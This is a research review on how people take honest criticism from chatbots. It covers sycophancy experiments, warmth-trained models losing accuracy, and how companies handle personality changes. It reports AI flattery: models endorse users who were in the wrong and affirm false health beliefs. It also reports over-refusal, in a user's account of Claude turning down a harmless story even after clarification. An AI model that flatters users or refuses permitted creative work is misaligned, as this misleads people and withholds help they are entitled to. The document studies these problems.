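To find out whether the source of feedback matters in itself, researchers have to keep the feedback constant. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (April 2026), Morris and Maes had 148 people with little or no programming experience work through a lesson on making pictures with code. At four points, participants received comments that mixed encouragement with corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from the same instructions, but the wording varied because each participant had written different code.

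One group learned that an AI had written the comments, which arrived after 5 seconds. A second group learned the same thing but waited 60 seconds for the comments. The third also waited 60 seconds but was told that a human teaching assistant had written them. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of the label from that of waiting, two effects that earlier studies had mixed up.

The planned comparison included only those in the third group who believed the label or were unsure. They spent 948 seconds on each part of the lesson, against 741 seconds for people who knew that their equally slow comments came from an AI. This difference (p = .013) missed the stricter threshold of .01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. Participants who believed the label or were unsure didn't write significantly longer or more complex programs, or rate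 the comments as significantly more helpful. The delay itself also had an effect, as people who received AI comments after a minute wrote more complex programs than those who received them almost at once.

Of the 50 people who were told that a human had written their comments, 23 didn't believe it. In an exploratory analysis, these 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with an AI and had waited as long (differences of 0.82 and 0.77 standard deviations). About 26% of them said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7–10% in the other groups. Their worse results than the AI group's suggest that disbelief did more than cancel the benefit of a human reader.

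Morris and Maes suggest that these participants felt deceived and withdrew. They cite research on "betrayal aversion", which found that people mind a bad outcome more when they attribute it to deliberate betrayal than to chance or incompetence. This part of the study is the most relevant to inferred motives, because a false label implies that somebody wanted to mislead.

But Morris and Maes didn't assign participants to believe or doubt, and they asked about belief only after the lesson. People who were bored or careless from the start might have skimmed the comments, written little and then said that they hadn't believed in the teaching assistant. Believers and doubters were similar in age, sex, coding experience and attitudes to AI, which makes this explanation less likely, but those traits don't show how diligent they were.

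The same problem affects the planned comparison. Suppose that in every group of 50 people, whether the assistant is labeled human or AI, 27 diligent people spend 900 seconds on each part and the other 23 spend 600, for an average of 762. If only the diligent people believe the "human" label and the researchers exclude those who don't, the "human" group will average 900 seconds and the AI group 762, even though the label didn't change how long anyone spent.

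The study also didn't isolate bad news, since every participant received encouragement along with the corrections. Its most useful lesson for unwelcome feedback may be that people's ratings can differ from their behaviour, since the groups found the comments about equally helpful but worked for different lengths of time. Similarly, a company that asks users to rate a blunter chatbot might learn little about whether they act on its criticism.

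### A prediction for chatbots that change

If people take bad news better from an AI because they see little purpose behind it, they should take it worse once they do see one. A personality change that users call deliberate gives them a purpose to see. This yields a prediction: **criticism from a chatbot loses the advantage of a neutral source once users see a purpose behind it.**

The prediction combines Garvey and colleagues' work on offers with research on bosses and teachers, and it remains untested on chatbots whose personalities have changed. It could also be wrong from its first step, because if Williams's results are the better guide, an AI has little advantage to lose when it delivers bad news.

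Acceptance of bad news should also depend on which purpose users infer. Someone who thinks the company wants to keep people chatting would expect its chatbot to flatter them. Criticism goes against that interest, so this user has a reason to take it more seriously. A user who suspects cost-cutting can explain why the replies are short, but not why they are negative. And someone who thinks the company made its chatbot blunter to help people improve might accept criticism more readily than before, as the employees Wu and Leung surveyed did when they thought criticism was for their benefit.

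The prediction is strongest for users who think the company ordered harsher criticism of everything, because that would make criticism less informative. Suppose half of a woman's business plans are weak, and she believes her old chatbot criticised 50% of the weak plans and 5% of the good ones. On those figures, a plan it criticised had a 91% chance of being weak (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025)). She thinks the new version criticises 90% of weak plans and 60% of good ones, so a plan it criticises has only a 60% chance of being weak (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30)).

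Given her assumptions, she is right to give the new criticism less weight, even if she doesn't think anyone is hostile to her. But her assumptions may be wrong. If the company changed only the tone and the chatbot is as selective as before, a criticised plan still has a 91% chance of being weak, and she will go ahead with bad plans she would once have dropped.

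## What happens to honest feedback when a model becomes less agreeable

Users who complain that a chatbot has become less agreeable may mean that it is less friendly, praises them less, disagrees more or refuses more requests. These changes can happen separately, and they affect honest feedback in different ways. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with chatbots whose manner stayed fixed, so it shows how people respond to a candid chatbot, and only indirectly how they respond when a familiar one becomes candid.

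### Four changes that can feel like one

Suppose a man wants to open a café. Rent and wages will cost $12,000 a month, he makes $2 on each cup of coffee, and he expects to sell 80 cups a day. In a 30-day month he needs to sell 200 a day to cover his costs, so his plan would lose $7,200 a month. A chatbot could give him this correct judgement in several ways:

| What has changed | Reply |
|---|---|
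| Nothing | "What a brilliant idea, and how exciting for you! One worry: you need to sell 200 cups a day to cover your costs, and you expect 80." |
| Less warmth | "Brilliant idea. Covering costs takes 200 cups a day. The plan assumes 80." |
| Less flattery | "How exciting for you! Let's go through the numbers together. You need to sell 200 cups a day to cover your costs, and you expect 80." |
| More disagreement | "What a brilliant idea, and how exciting for you! But I don't think you should open on these figures. You need to sell 200 cups a day, and you expect 80." |
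| A refusal | "What a brilliant idea, and how exciting for you! But I can't write a loan application that promises a profit. You need to sell 200 cups a day, and you expect 80." |

The second and third replies include everything he needs to know about the plan. The fourth adds a recommendation, which could be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. The refusal denies him the application he asked for, and he may remember that better than the reason for it.

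Real updates often change several of these at once. A very flattering chatbot might also never have mentioned the problem, so the man first hears the bad news in the same week that the tone changes. He could easily mistake the news for part of the new tone.

People can tell some of these qualities apart when researchers ask about them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. Participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots about two standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, but only half a standard deviation higher on excitement.

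Users may not notice differences in a model's personality while they are busy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not describe a difference, and one explained that "if you're so stuck in your head" you don't notice. Users may also get a different impression from the one a company intends. Triantoro, in *AIs have 'personalities'*, points out that a model meant to be neutral may feel cold.

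### Agreement, apologies and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team led from Stanford University, tested how a model's agreement affects people who ask it for advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of cases taken from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

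The Decoder recounts one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

For general requests for advice, the overall figure includes only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 requests, so the figure excludes most replies to these requests because they took no explicit side.

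Three experiments with 2,405 people compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had found them at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
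|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Yet people preferred the support, rating the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

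The first experiment also separated agreement from tone by presenting each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If this holds more widely, making a chatbot colder but no less agreeable will not make its advice less misleading.

In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had, but the reply didn't influence them more. This suggests that thinking less of an adviser doesn't necessarily make people less likely to be swayed by the advice.

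These experiments are a poor test of ordinary candour, because the critical chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and so would condemn even someone who had behaved well. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

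### When the chatbot is candid but respectful

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. Two versions were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

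The researchers ran standard tests on each version, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which the user was less confident | Words users added to their emails |
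|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.6% | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 8.8 |

The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but people who discussed policy with it gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also found it less satisfying than any other version and trusted it less than the baseline.

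Participants still took the honest feedback into account. They changed their opinions about as often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions. Those who received objective feedback on their emails added the most words, although only the difference from the mildly sycophantic version was statistically significant. Another AI model graded the final emails as about equally good. Since the ratings come from the discussions and the revisions from the emails, the study can't show that the same person both disliked the feedback and used it.

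Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and disagreement separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but one supported the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. After 500 people had talked briefly with all three about a personal problem, 54.6% chose to continue with the supportive one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Disagreement can therefore lower users' approval of a chatbot even if its tone stays the same. But nearly half preferred one of the other two, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value its objectivity.

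Disagreement can also make a chatbot seem biased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss polarising topics, such as gun control and abortion, with a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their beliefs, others to one that challenged them, and the rest to one without special instructions. Participants thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, but the challenging chatbot still made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants said a chatbot that opposed their views was rigid and inconsistent.

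These impressions help explain how a user could mistake candour for hostility. People who are used to praise may find a newly candid chatbot disrespectful and biased, and if they know that its maker has just updated it, they may blame the maker.

### Evidence that people don't simply want more agreement

Other experiments found that agreement doesn't always appeal to users. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinions or kept a balanced view, and that either complimented them or used a neutral tone. Adapting to the user's opinions made the chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust when it also gave compliments, but had the opposite effects when its tone was neutral.

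One possible explanation is that users see flattery and agreement together as an attempt to manipulate them, but see agreement alone as an independent opinion. A company that removed only the flattery could then make a model's bad advice more convincing. The man with the café might dismiss a chatbot that calls his idea brilliant, but believe one that calls his forecast realistic in a sober tone.

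*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) challenges the usual worries most directly. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money and predicting the stock market. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected AI advice to push people further apart. The slanted advice apparently still contained useful information, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

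The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less interested in using it again.

This may be compatible with the Stanford finding that people prefer sycophantic AI, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already agreeable, with an even more agreeable one. Naveed and Fain made both kinds of comparison. People rated their sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline, but rated the objective version lower. Today's chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want. If so, a company would gain little approval by adding flattery, but could lose some by making its chatbot much more candid.

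### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A company could defend a colder chatbot by saying that friendliness had made it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides some support for this. The Oxford researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the warmer replies and compared each with its original version.

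The warm models made more errors on every kind of question:

| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the originals' on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. The paper's abstract puts the increase in errors at 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the 7.4-point average.

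The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary gives an example of what a warm model might write about the myth that coughing stops a heart attack: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" The original models mostly identify the claim as false.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the increase in errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

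Warmth made the models less accurate, but of the three models made colder, only one clearly improved, and the other two performed much like their originals. Someone whose chatbot turns cold therefore has little reason to assume that it has become more honest or that its judgement has improved.

The warm replies contained empathy and informal wording, but also validating language, which is close to flattery. The study therefore can't show whether friendliness alone would do the same damage. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that models could learn from examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. When they asked for warmth through a system prompt instead of training the models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, so the size of any trade-off depends partly on how a company changes the tone.

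### Reading new candour by old standards

People who use a flattering chatbot for months may learn to discount its praise. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users allow for the sycophancy they expect, so it distorts their decisions only when there is more than they are used to. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more after AI advice than less frequent users did.

If they are right, an unannounced change in the other direction could mislead users too. Imagine that the chatbot rates business plans out of ten and has always added two points to please the man with the café. He has learned to treat an 8 as a 6. The company then removes the flattery without telling him. The chatbot gives his next plan an honest 6, and out of habit he reads it as a 4. He may drop a plan that needed only another draft, or decide that the chatbot has turned against him. If he knew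 about the change, he could stop subtracting two points.

The loss may also feel greater after long use. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who discussed personal problems with a supportive chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier sessions. This feeling grew faster than with a neutral chatbot. The experiment didn't test how people would react if the supportive chatbot were taken away or made more critical.

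Many users have asked for less flattery, including those whose protests led to the April 2025 rollback, and they might welcome a more candid chatbot. But disliking absurd praise is different from wanting criticism. Someone may laugh at a chatbot that admires a stranger's terrible business idea and still be hurt when it finds fault with their own. Sun and Wang's participants trusted the chatbot most when it agreed with them without gushing. A company that heard only the complaints about flattery might therefore wrongly conclude that its users wanted more disagreement.

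### One user's account of pushback

In *I used to love Claude*, an article for Android Authority, Andrew Grush (2026) describes how Claude, once a valued collaborator, came to seem less cooperative, preachy and too quick to suspect bad intentions over several weeks. Claude refused to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims, saying it was uncomfortable presenting such material as fact. Grush replied that only the aliens presented it as fact and that the writings might turn out to be forged, but Claude still refused. When Grush repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Claude developed the scenario without objecting.

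Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety measures to satisfy the US government, which had called the company's Fable 5 model a security risk. The timing fits, because Grush noticed the change some time after Fable 5 first became unavailable. Problems with several models also seemed to point to a company-wide policy. But a general tightening would not explain why Grush had very little trouble with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same prompts also got a different answer on the second attempt, which counts against a fixed ban on such stories.

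In the article's reader poll, 36% of the 168 votes went to the option that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14% to having had a problem once or twice, and 39% to having had none. The poll can't show how common the problem was, because readers chose whether to vote and did so beneath a headline about the latest models ruining Claude.

Grush complained mainly about refusals and suspicion, not about a cold tone or harsh feedback. A user in this position may still become less willing to accept the chatbot's next criticism, even if it is sound.

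### When users are right to resist

If Grush's account is accurate, Claude misunderstood the story and Grush was right to object. But in *Invisible Saboteurs*, one participant rejected a good correction. The chatbot said the problem was overfitting, meaning that a model had learned its training examples too closely. The participant kept doubting this and rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it. A survey that counted only rejected criticism would put both people in the same category.

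Instructions can also make a chatbot harder to talk out of an answer without making its answers more accurate. Naveed and Fain's objective version was the best at sticking to correct answers under pressure, but on a test of difficult general-knowledge questions without any pressure, it scored 53%, about the same as the other three versions.

The man with the café could also have a good reason to push back. Suppose the chatbot has overlooked the lunches in his plan, which would bring in $8,000 a month after ingredients. Together with $4,800 from coffee, they would cover his costs and leave $800. An honest chatbot should change its mind when he points this out. If it kept insisting that the café would lose money, he should ignore it, whatever he thought of its tone.

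### An experiment on changed chatbots

None of these experiments changed the manner of a chatbot that participants already knew and then measured whether they accepted its criticism. Participants in the study that offered a choice of three chatbots experienced different styles one after another, but as separate models labelled A, B and C. A better test would vary the change in manner, the explanation for it and whether the criticism is correct.

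Participants could first spend two weeks with a warm, flattering chatbot, using it to estimate the first-year sales of real small businesses from their original plans. The researchers would know the actual sales. The experiment would then have four parts:

1. **The change.** For some participants, chosen at random, the chatbot stays the same. For others it loses its warmth, stops flattering them or disagrees more often. Refusals would need a separate experiment, since a chatbot that refuses gives no estimate for people to accept.
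2. **The explanation.** Participants whose chatbot changes either hear nothing or learn that the change was a side effect, a way to save money or an attempt to give more useful criticism.
3. **The criticism.** The chatbot tells every participant that some of their estimates are too high. Half of these criticisms are correct and half are wrong.
4. **The measurements.** The researchers calculate the weight of advice and ask participants why they think the chatbot changed. Half of the participants answer that question only after revising their estimates, in case it makes people suspicious.

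Another group should use the blunter chatbot from the first day. If this group accepts its criticism and the group that experienced the change does not, the change itself is the problem. If both groups reject the criticism equally, the chatbot's bluntness is more likely the cause. The explanations given to participants would also have to be believable, since many people in Morris and Maes's experiment doubted the label on their feedback.

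The researchers should report the weight of correct and incorrect advice separately, as these invented results show:

| | Weight of correct advice | Weight of wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After: people trust everything less | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After: people check more carefully | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Average acceptance of the chatbot's advice falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the first, people lose good advice without gaining any protection against bad advice, while in the second they use the chatbot better than before.

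Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two explanations requires about 400 people per explanation, or 1,600 for all four, not counting the groups that see no change. Testing whether an explanation matters more for a cold chatbot than for a disagreeing one would require several times as many.

The results could also show whether users dislike the company in general or specifically doubt its chatbot's advice. Cost-cutting gives users no reason to doubt the chatbot's figures, so if that explanation makes them reject the figures, their anger at the company has probably affected how they judge the advice.

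## How companies respond, and what the response changes

A company can warn users before it changes a chatbot. Once they object, it can explain the change, apologise, bring back the old version or let users adjust the tone. These responses affect different parts of a user's reasoning. An explanation may change the motive she infers, while a restored version may persuade her that her companion isn't gone. Most of the evidence comes from research on accused people and companies, or from studies in which people judged invented errors and imagined updates. There is little evidence about users of chatbots that really changed, beyond the public record of what companies did and how users reacted.

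### Advance notice and explanations

A user who knows a change is coming doesn't have to work out whether it happened or whether the company intended it. She can also save her chats or finish a project before the change. Nobody appears to have tested whether notice makes a changed chatbot easier to accept. The experiments by John and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it does, since people disliked the bearer of bad news more when the news was unexpected.

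Users protested against both removals of GPT-4o, the sudden one in 2025 and the one OpenAI announced two weeks ahead in 2026, so the two cases don't show whether advance notice softens the reaction. The second protest might have been angrier without the notice, but the notice also gave campaigners time to organise. It confirmed that the retirement was deliberate, which users would hardly have doubted, but they still argued about the motive.

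Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a more gradual approach. Before an update, a company would assess how users were likely to interpret it, including whom they would hold responsible. It could run the old and new models in parallel for a while, and a companion could mention the coming change in conversation. Users could export a record of their chats in an open format. Running two models costs money, though, and a company retiring a model to save computing power has little reason to keep both running for long.

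A company can't announce a change it doesn't foresee, like a bug or the way OpenAI's model began flattering users in April 2025. It can only explain the change afterwards. The explanation can give users a cause they hadn't considered, such as a bug or a staged rollout, and so weaken the case that the company changed the model's personality on purpose.

Explaining a deliberate trade-off, such as a colder tone in exchange for fewer factual errors, is riskier because, on Machery's account, it could strengthen the impression of intent. It may still lead users to infer a better motive, such as reducing errors rather than saving money.

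### Apology or denial

An apology admits wrongdoing, which should lower trust, but it also expresses regret, which suggests that the accused will avoid doing it again. Someone who denies the accusation may escape blame but gives no sign of meaning to improve. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) compared the two responses in two studies, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Apology repaired more trust when the accusation concerned competence, meaning the skills a job requires, while denial repaired more when it concerned integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the other person finds acceptable.

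Their explanation is that people draw different conclusions from a single act in the two cases. A player who hits one home run has shown that he can do it, even if he strikes out afterwards, while someone who embezzles once is seen as an embezzler, however honestly he behaves later. An apology for a mistake admits little because skilled people also make mistakes, but an apology for dishonesty confirms an act that people believe only a dishonest person would commit. In *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about the research, co-author Kurt Dirks says that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later "displays of repentance".

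When a chatbot's tone changes, one user may think the company botched an update, while another may think it secretly made the chatbot curt to save money. If the company writes "We're sorry that replies became colder", the first user may be satisfied, but the second may take it as a confession. If it writes "We did not do this", the second user may be reassured if she believes it, but the first will wonder whether anyone is going to fix the problem.

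A company can deny the intent that users read into a change and apologise for the mistake, as Anthropic came close to doing in its account of Claude Code's decline in spring 2026. The findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that this combination should work well. But a company that did have that intent might say the same thing because it works, so users can't learn much from the statement alone.

A false denial is risky, however. Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied the accusation, and that the reverse was true when evidence of innocence emerged. A company whose customers keep detailed logs, as some of Claude Code's users did, has more reason to expect that a false denial will be exposed.

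A later experiment suggests that denial can work even when the evidence contradicts it. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, told participants about a company accused of corruption. Even when the evidence was strong, denial did more than an apology to restore the company's apparent integrity and concern for others, although the researchers had expected it to lose its advantage. It did as well as an apology in restoring the company's apparent ability and people's willingness to trust it. But the experiment measured immediate reactions, and a false denial may harm the company later.

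Fuoli and colleagues note that most earlier experiments on corporate crises found apology more effective. Those results are compatible with theirs, because many of the earlier experiments used accidents such as plane crashes, where the company can't deny what happened and people may blame incompetence more than dishonesty.

Neither study involved anything like a chatbot's tone. Kim and colleagues focused on people with little shared history, whereas a chatbot's user may have talked to it daily for years. Corruption is also far worse than curtness. And many disputes are about a decision the company made openly, so it has nothing to deny. Altman could admit that suddenly removing GPT-4o had been a mistake, but protesters wanted the model itself.

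### When the chatbot apologises

Chatbots often apologize when users complain to them. *Who's Sorry Now* tested which kinds of apology people prefer. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making one of three errors. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, cited an article that didn't exist, or confused the time zone of a reservation. Participants then chose between two apologies, drawn from three kinds. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one gave a cause, and the empathic one acknowledged how the error might affect people. The chatbot then corrected the error in the same way each time.

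| Error | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic preferred to both others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

People who felt a stronger need to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose explanations. This fits the idea that an unexpected change makes people look for a cause. But when the chatbot explained its biased advice by pointing to stereotypes in its training data, some participants thought it was making excuses. A company that attributes a hurtful change to its "reward signals" might get the same reaction.

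The study can't show that apologising is better than saying nothing, because every option included an apology. It measured which apology people preferred, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards. It also left out flattery, and none of the chatbot's errors was a change in personality. In every conversation, the chatbot fixed its mistake and Alice thanked it. A user whose chatbot has turned cold may instead get an apology followed by another cold reply.

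A chatbot's apology is not an apology from its company. The study draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, in which the person apologising has the standing to accept blame and commits to reform. A chatbot didn't choose the update that changed it and can't promise anything about the next one. Many participants seemed to recognise these limits. When asked how much responsibility chatbots have, 39% described them as code that can't act by itself, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them.

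Such an apology is also poor evidence that anything changed. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, current chatbots readily take responsibility for whatever displeases a user. So a chatbot would probably apologise for becoming colder even if its company hadn't changed it, and the user might take the apology as confirmation.

### Giving the old version back

Replika and OpenAI both responded to protests by restoring what they had taken away, at least for some users. De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of offering a return to the original in their fourth study, which asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that the company had updated their app. Half imagined that the companion thought and acted as before. The others imagined that it was cold, had lost interest in deep interactions and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Within each group, about half also read that the company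 would let users return to the original companion. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The offer of a way back reduced mourning by about 12 points when the companion had turned cold (d = 0.44), but increased it by about 8 points when nothing had changed (d = 0.40). The researchers suggest that the offer made these users wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see. A company that makes the offer to every user may therefore worry people who had noticed no difference.

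De Freitas and colleagues had expected the option to go back to comfort people who already felt that their companion was a different individual. The results better fit the explanation that people who could go back were less likely to feel this in the first place. The researchers chose this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs another test. The option also left much of the damage in place. Among participants who could go back, those with a cold companion scored 70 out of 100 for identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for those whose companion was unchanged.

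A company might not have to restore everything. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw coldness as a greater threat to a companion's identity than the loss of its facial expressions. This suggests a companion's manner towards the user matters more than its appearance.

The study didn't ask whom participants blamed, and restoring a model could affect blame differently from grief. A company that brings a model back within days shows that it could have kept the model available. That makes the removal look more like a choice, even though it reduces the loss. The return may also be partial and temporary, as it was for GPT-4o.

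Restoring an old model also restores its faults. When Kirgis and colleagues tested both models in the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. Some users who got back a model they saw as a friend therefore also got back one that gave worse advice. That may have mattered little to someone who relied on GPT-4o to edit fiction, but it could have mattered a great deal to someone with paranoid beliefs.

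### Letting users set the tone

If users can adjust a chatbot's warmth, the company doesn't have to find one tone that suits everyone. Reactance theory suggests a further benefit, since people who can change a cold default have lost less freedom than people who are stuck with it. The woman whose evening chatbot turned curt could move a slider and return to her conversation, perhaps without ever needing to decide whether the company had meant to hurt her.

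The January 2026 study *From Fixed to Flexible* gave 60 people this kind of control. They talked to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team they had to lead. Before each conversation, they set eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience, and could move one after each exchange.

Participants' average trust in automated agents was 3.57 before the study, and their average trust in this chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. The paper reports the difference as a gain in trust, but it compares automated agents in general with one chatbot that most participants had enjoyed using. No group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, so the sliders may have contributed nothing to the increase.

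The settings people chose are more informative. The researchers thought the leadership task called for a guide, but 58% of participants ended up with a steady, obliging helper. One participant felt that the chatbot's harshness was "affecting how I see my team and my ability to lead", and prioritized decency, vibrancy and subservience. The criticism may have been unfair, but if it pointed to a real weakness, these settings gave the participant a way to stop hearing about it.

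Some people preferred a "more rough and honest" chatbot over a softer one because the rougher style sounded to them more like a friend. A few found the chatbot rude even though they had set its personality themselves. One couldn't imagine what personality all the sliders would produce together. Several asked for ready-made personalities that they could adjust.

A company could let users choose the wording of corrections without letting them turn corrections off. The man planning a café could choose between a cheerful warning and a dry one, but both would include the 200 cups a day he needs to sell. Separating tone from accuracy is hard in practice, since training models to be warm has made them less accurate. Optional personalities can also affect people who never choose them. OpenAI found that references to goblins had spread from its Nerdy style to the rest of ChatGPT.

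### Endings planned in advance

Some companies may want users to rely less on a companion, or may have to close it down. Poonsiriwong and colleagues noticed that forum users who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. They designed four kinds of experience for companion apps, using a companion in the form of a cloud, because people know that clouds form and disperse:

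- **Closure.** When a user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the relationship. The companion may also propose this itself, describing the relationship as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end".
- **Restoration.** After the ending, the app reviews what the user has learned and suggests what to do next, so that they don't keep trying to repair the old companion.
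- **Practice.** Role play takes place in a clearly labelled mode with an exit button, as a rehearsal for a real conversation.
- **Relatedness.** The app encourages the user to contact a real person and helps them write the message.

With a planned ending, users would know the loss was deliberate and be told why. They might also share in the decision. But nobody has tested these designs on users. The people who left by choice may have been readier to leave. If so, a reluctant user won't get the same relief from the same farewell.

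A companion that proposes its own ending could also make users suspicious. Some users already blame the platform for breakup messages, and in this case they would be right, because the company would have planned the proposal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also acknowledge the danger of paternalism. Some of the people whose posts they read could talk about their gender or sexuality only with a companion, so an app that directs them back to human company may send them to people who reject them.

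### How complaints changed GPT-5

Complaints can also influence what a company builds next. After users objected to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5 that August as less sycophantic, with fewer emoji. Many users found it cold. About a week after the launch, OpenAI said it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because of feedback that it had felt too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and saying that internal tests showed no more sycophancy than in the previous GPT-5 personality.

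Users had little need to guess at the motive here, since OpenAI named the complaint it was responding to. But a change that satisfies some users can annoy others. BGR's writer, a longtime ChatGPT user, hadn't minded the colder GPT-5 and didn't want chatbots to be friendlier than necessary. Altman called customisation "the real solution". OpenAI had added selectable personalities to ChatGPT with GPT-5, and it later added controls for warmth and emoji while continuing to adjust the default tone.

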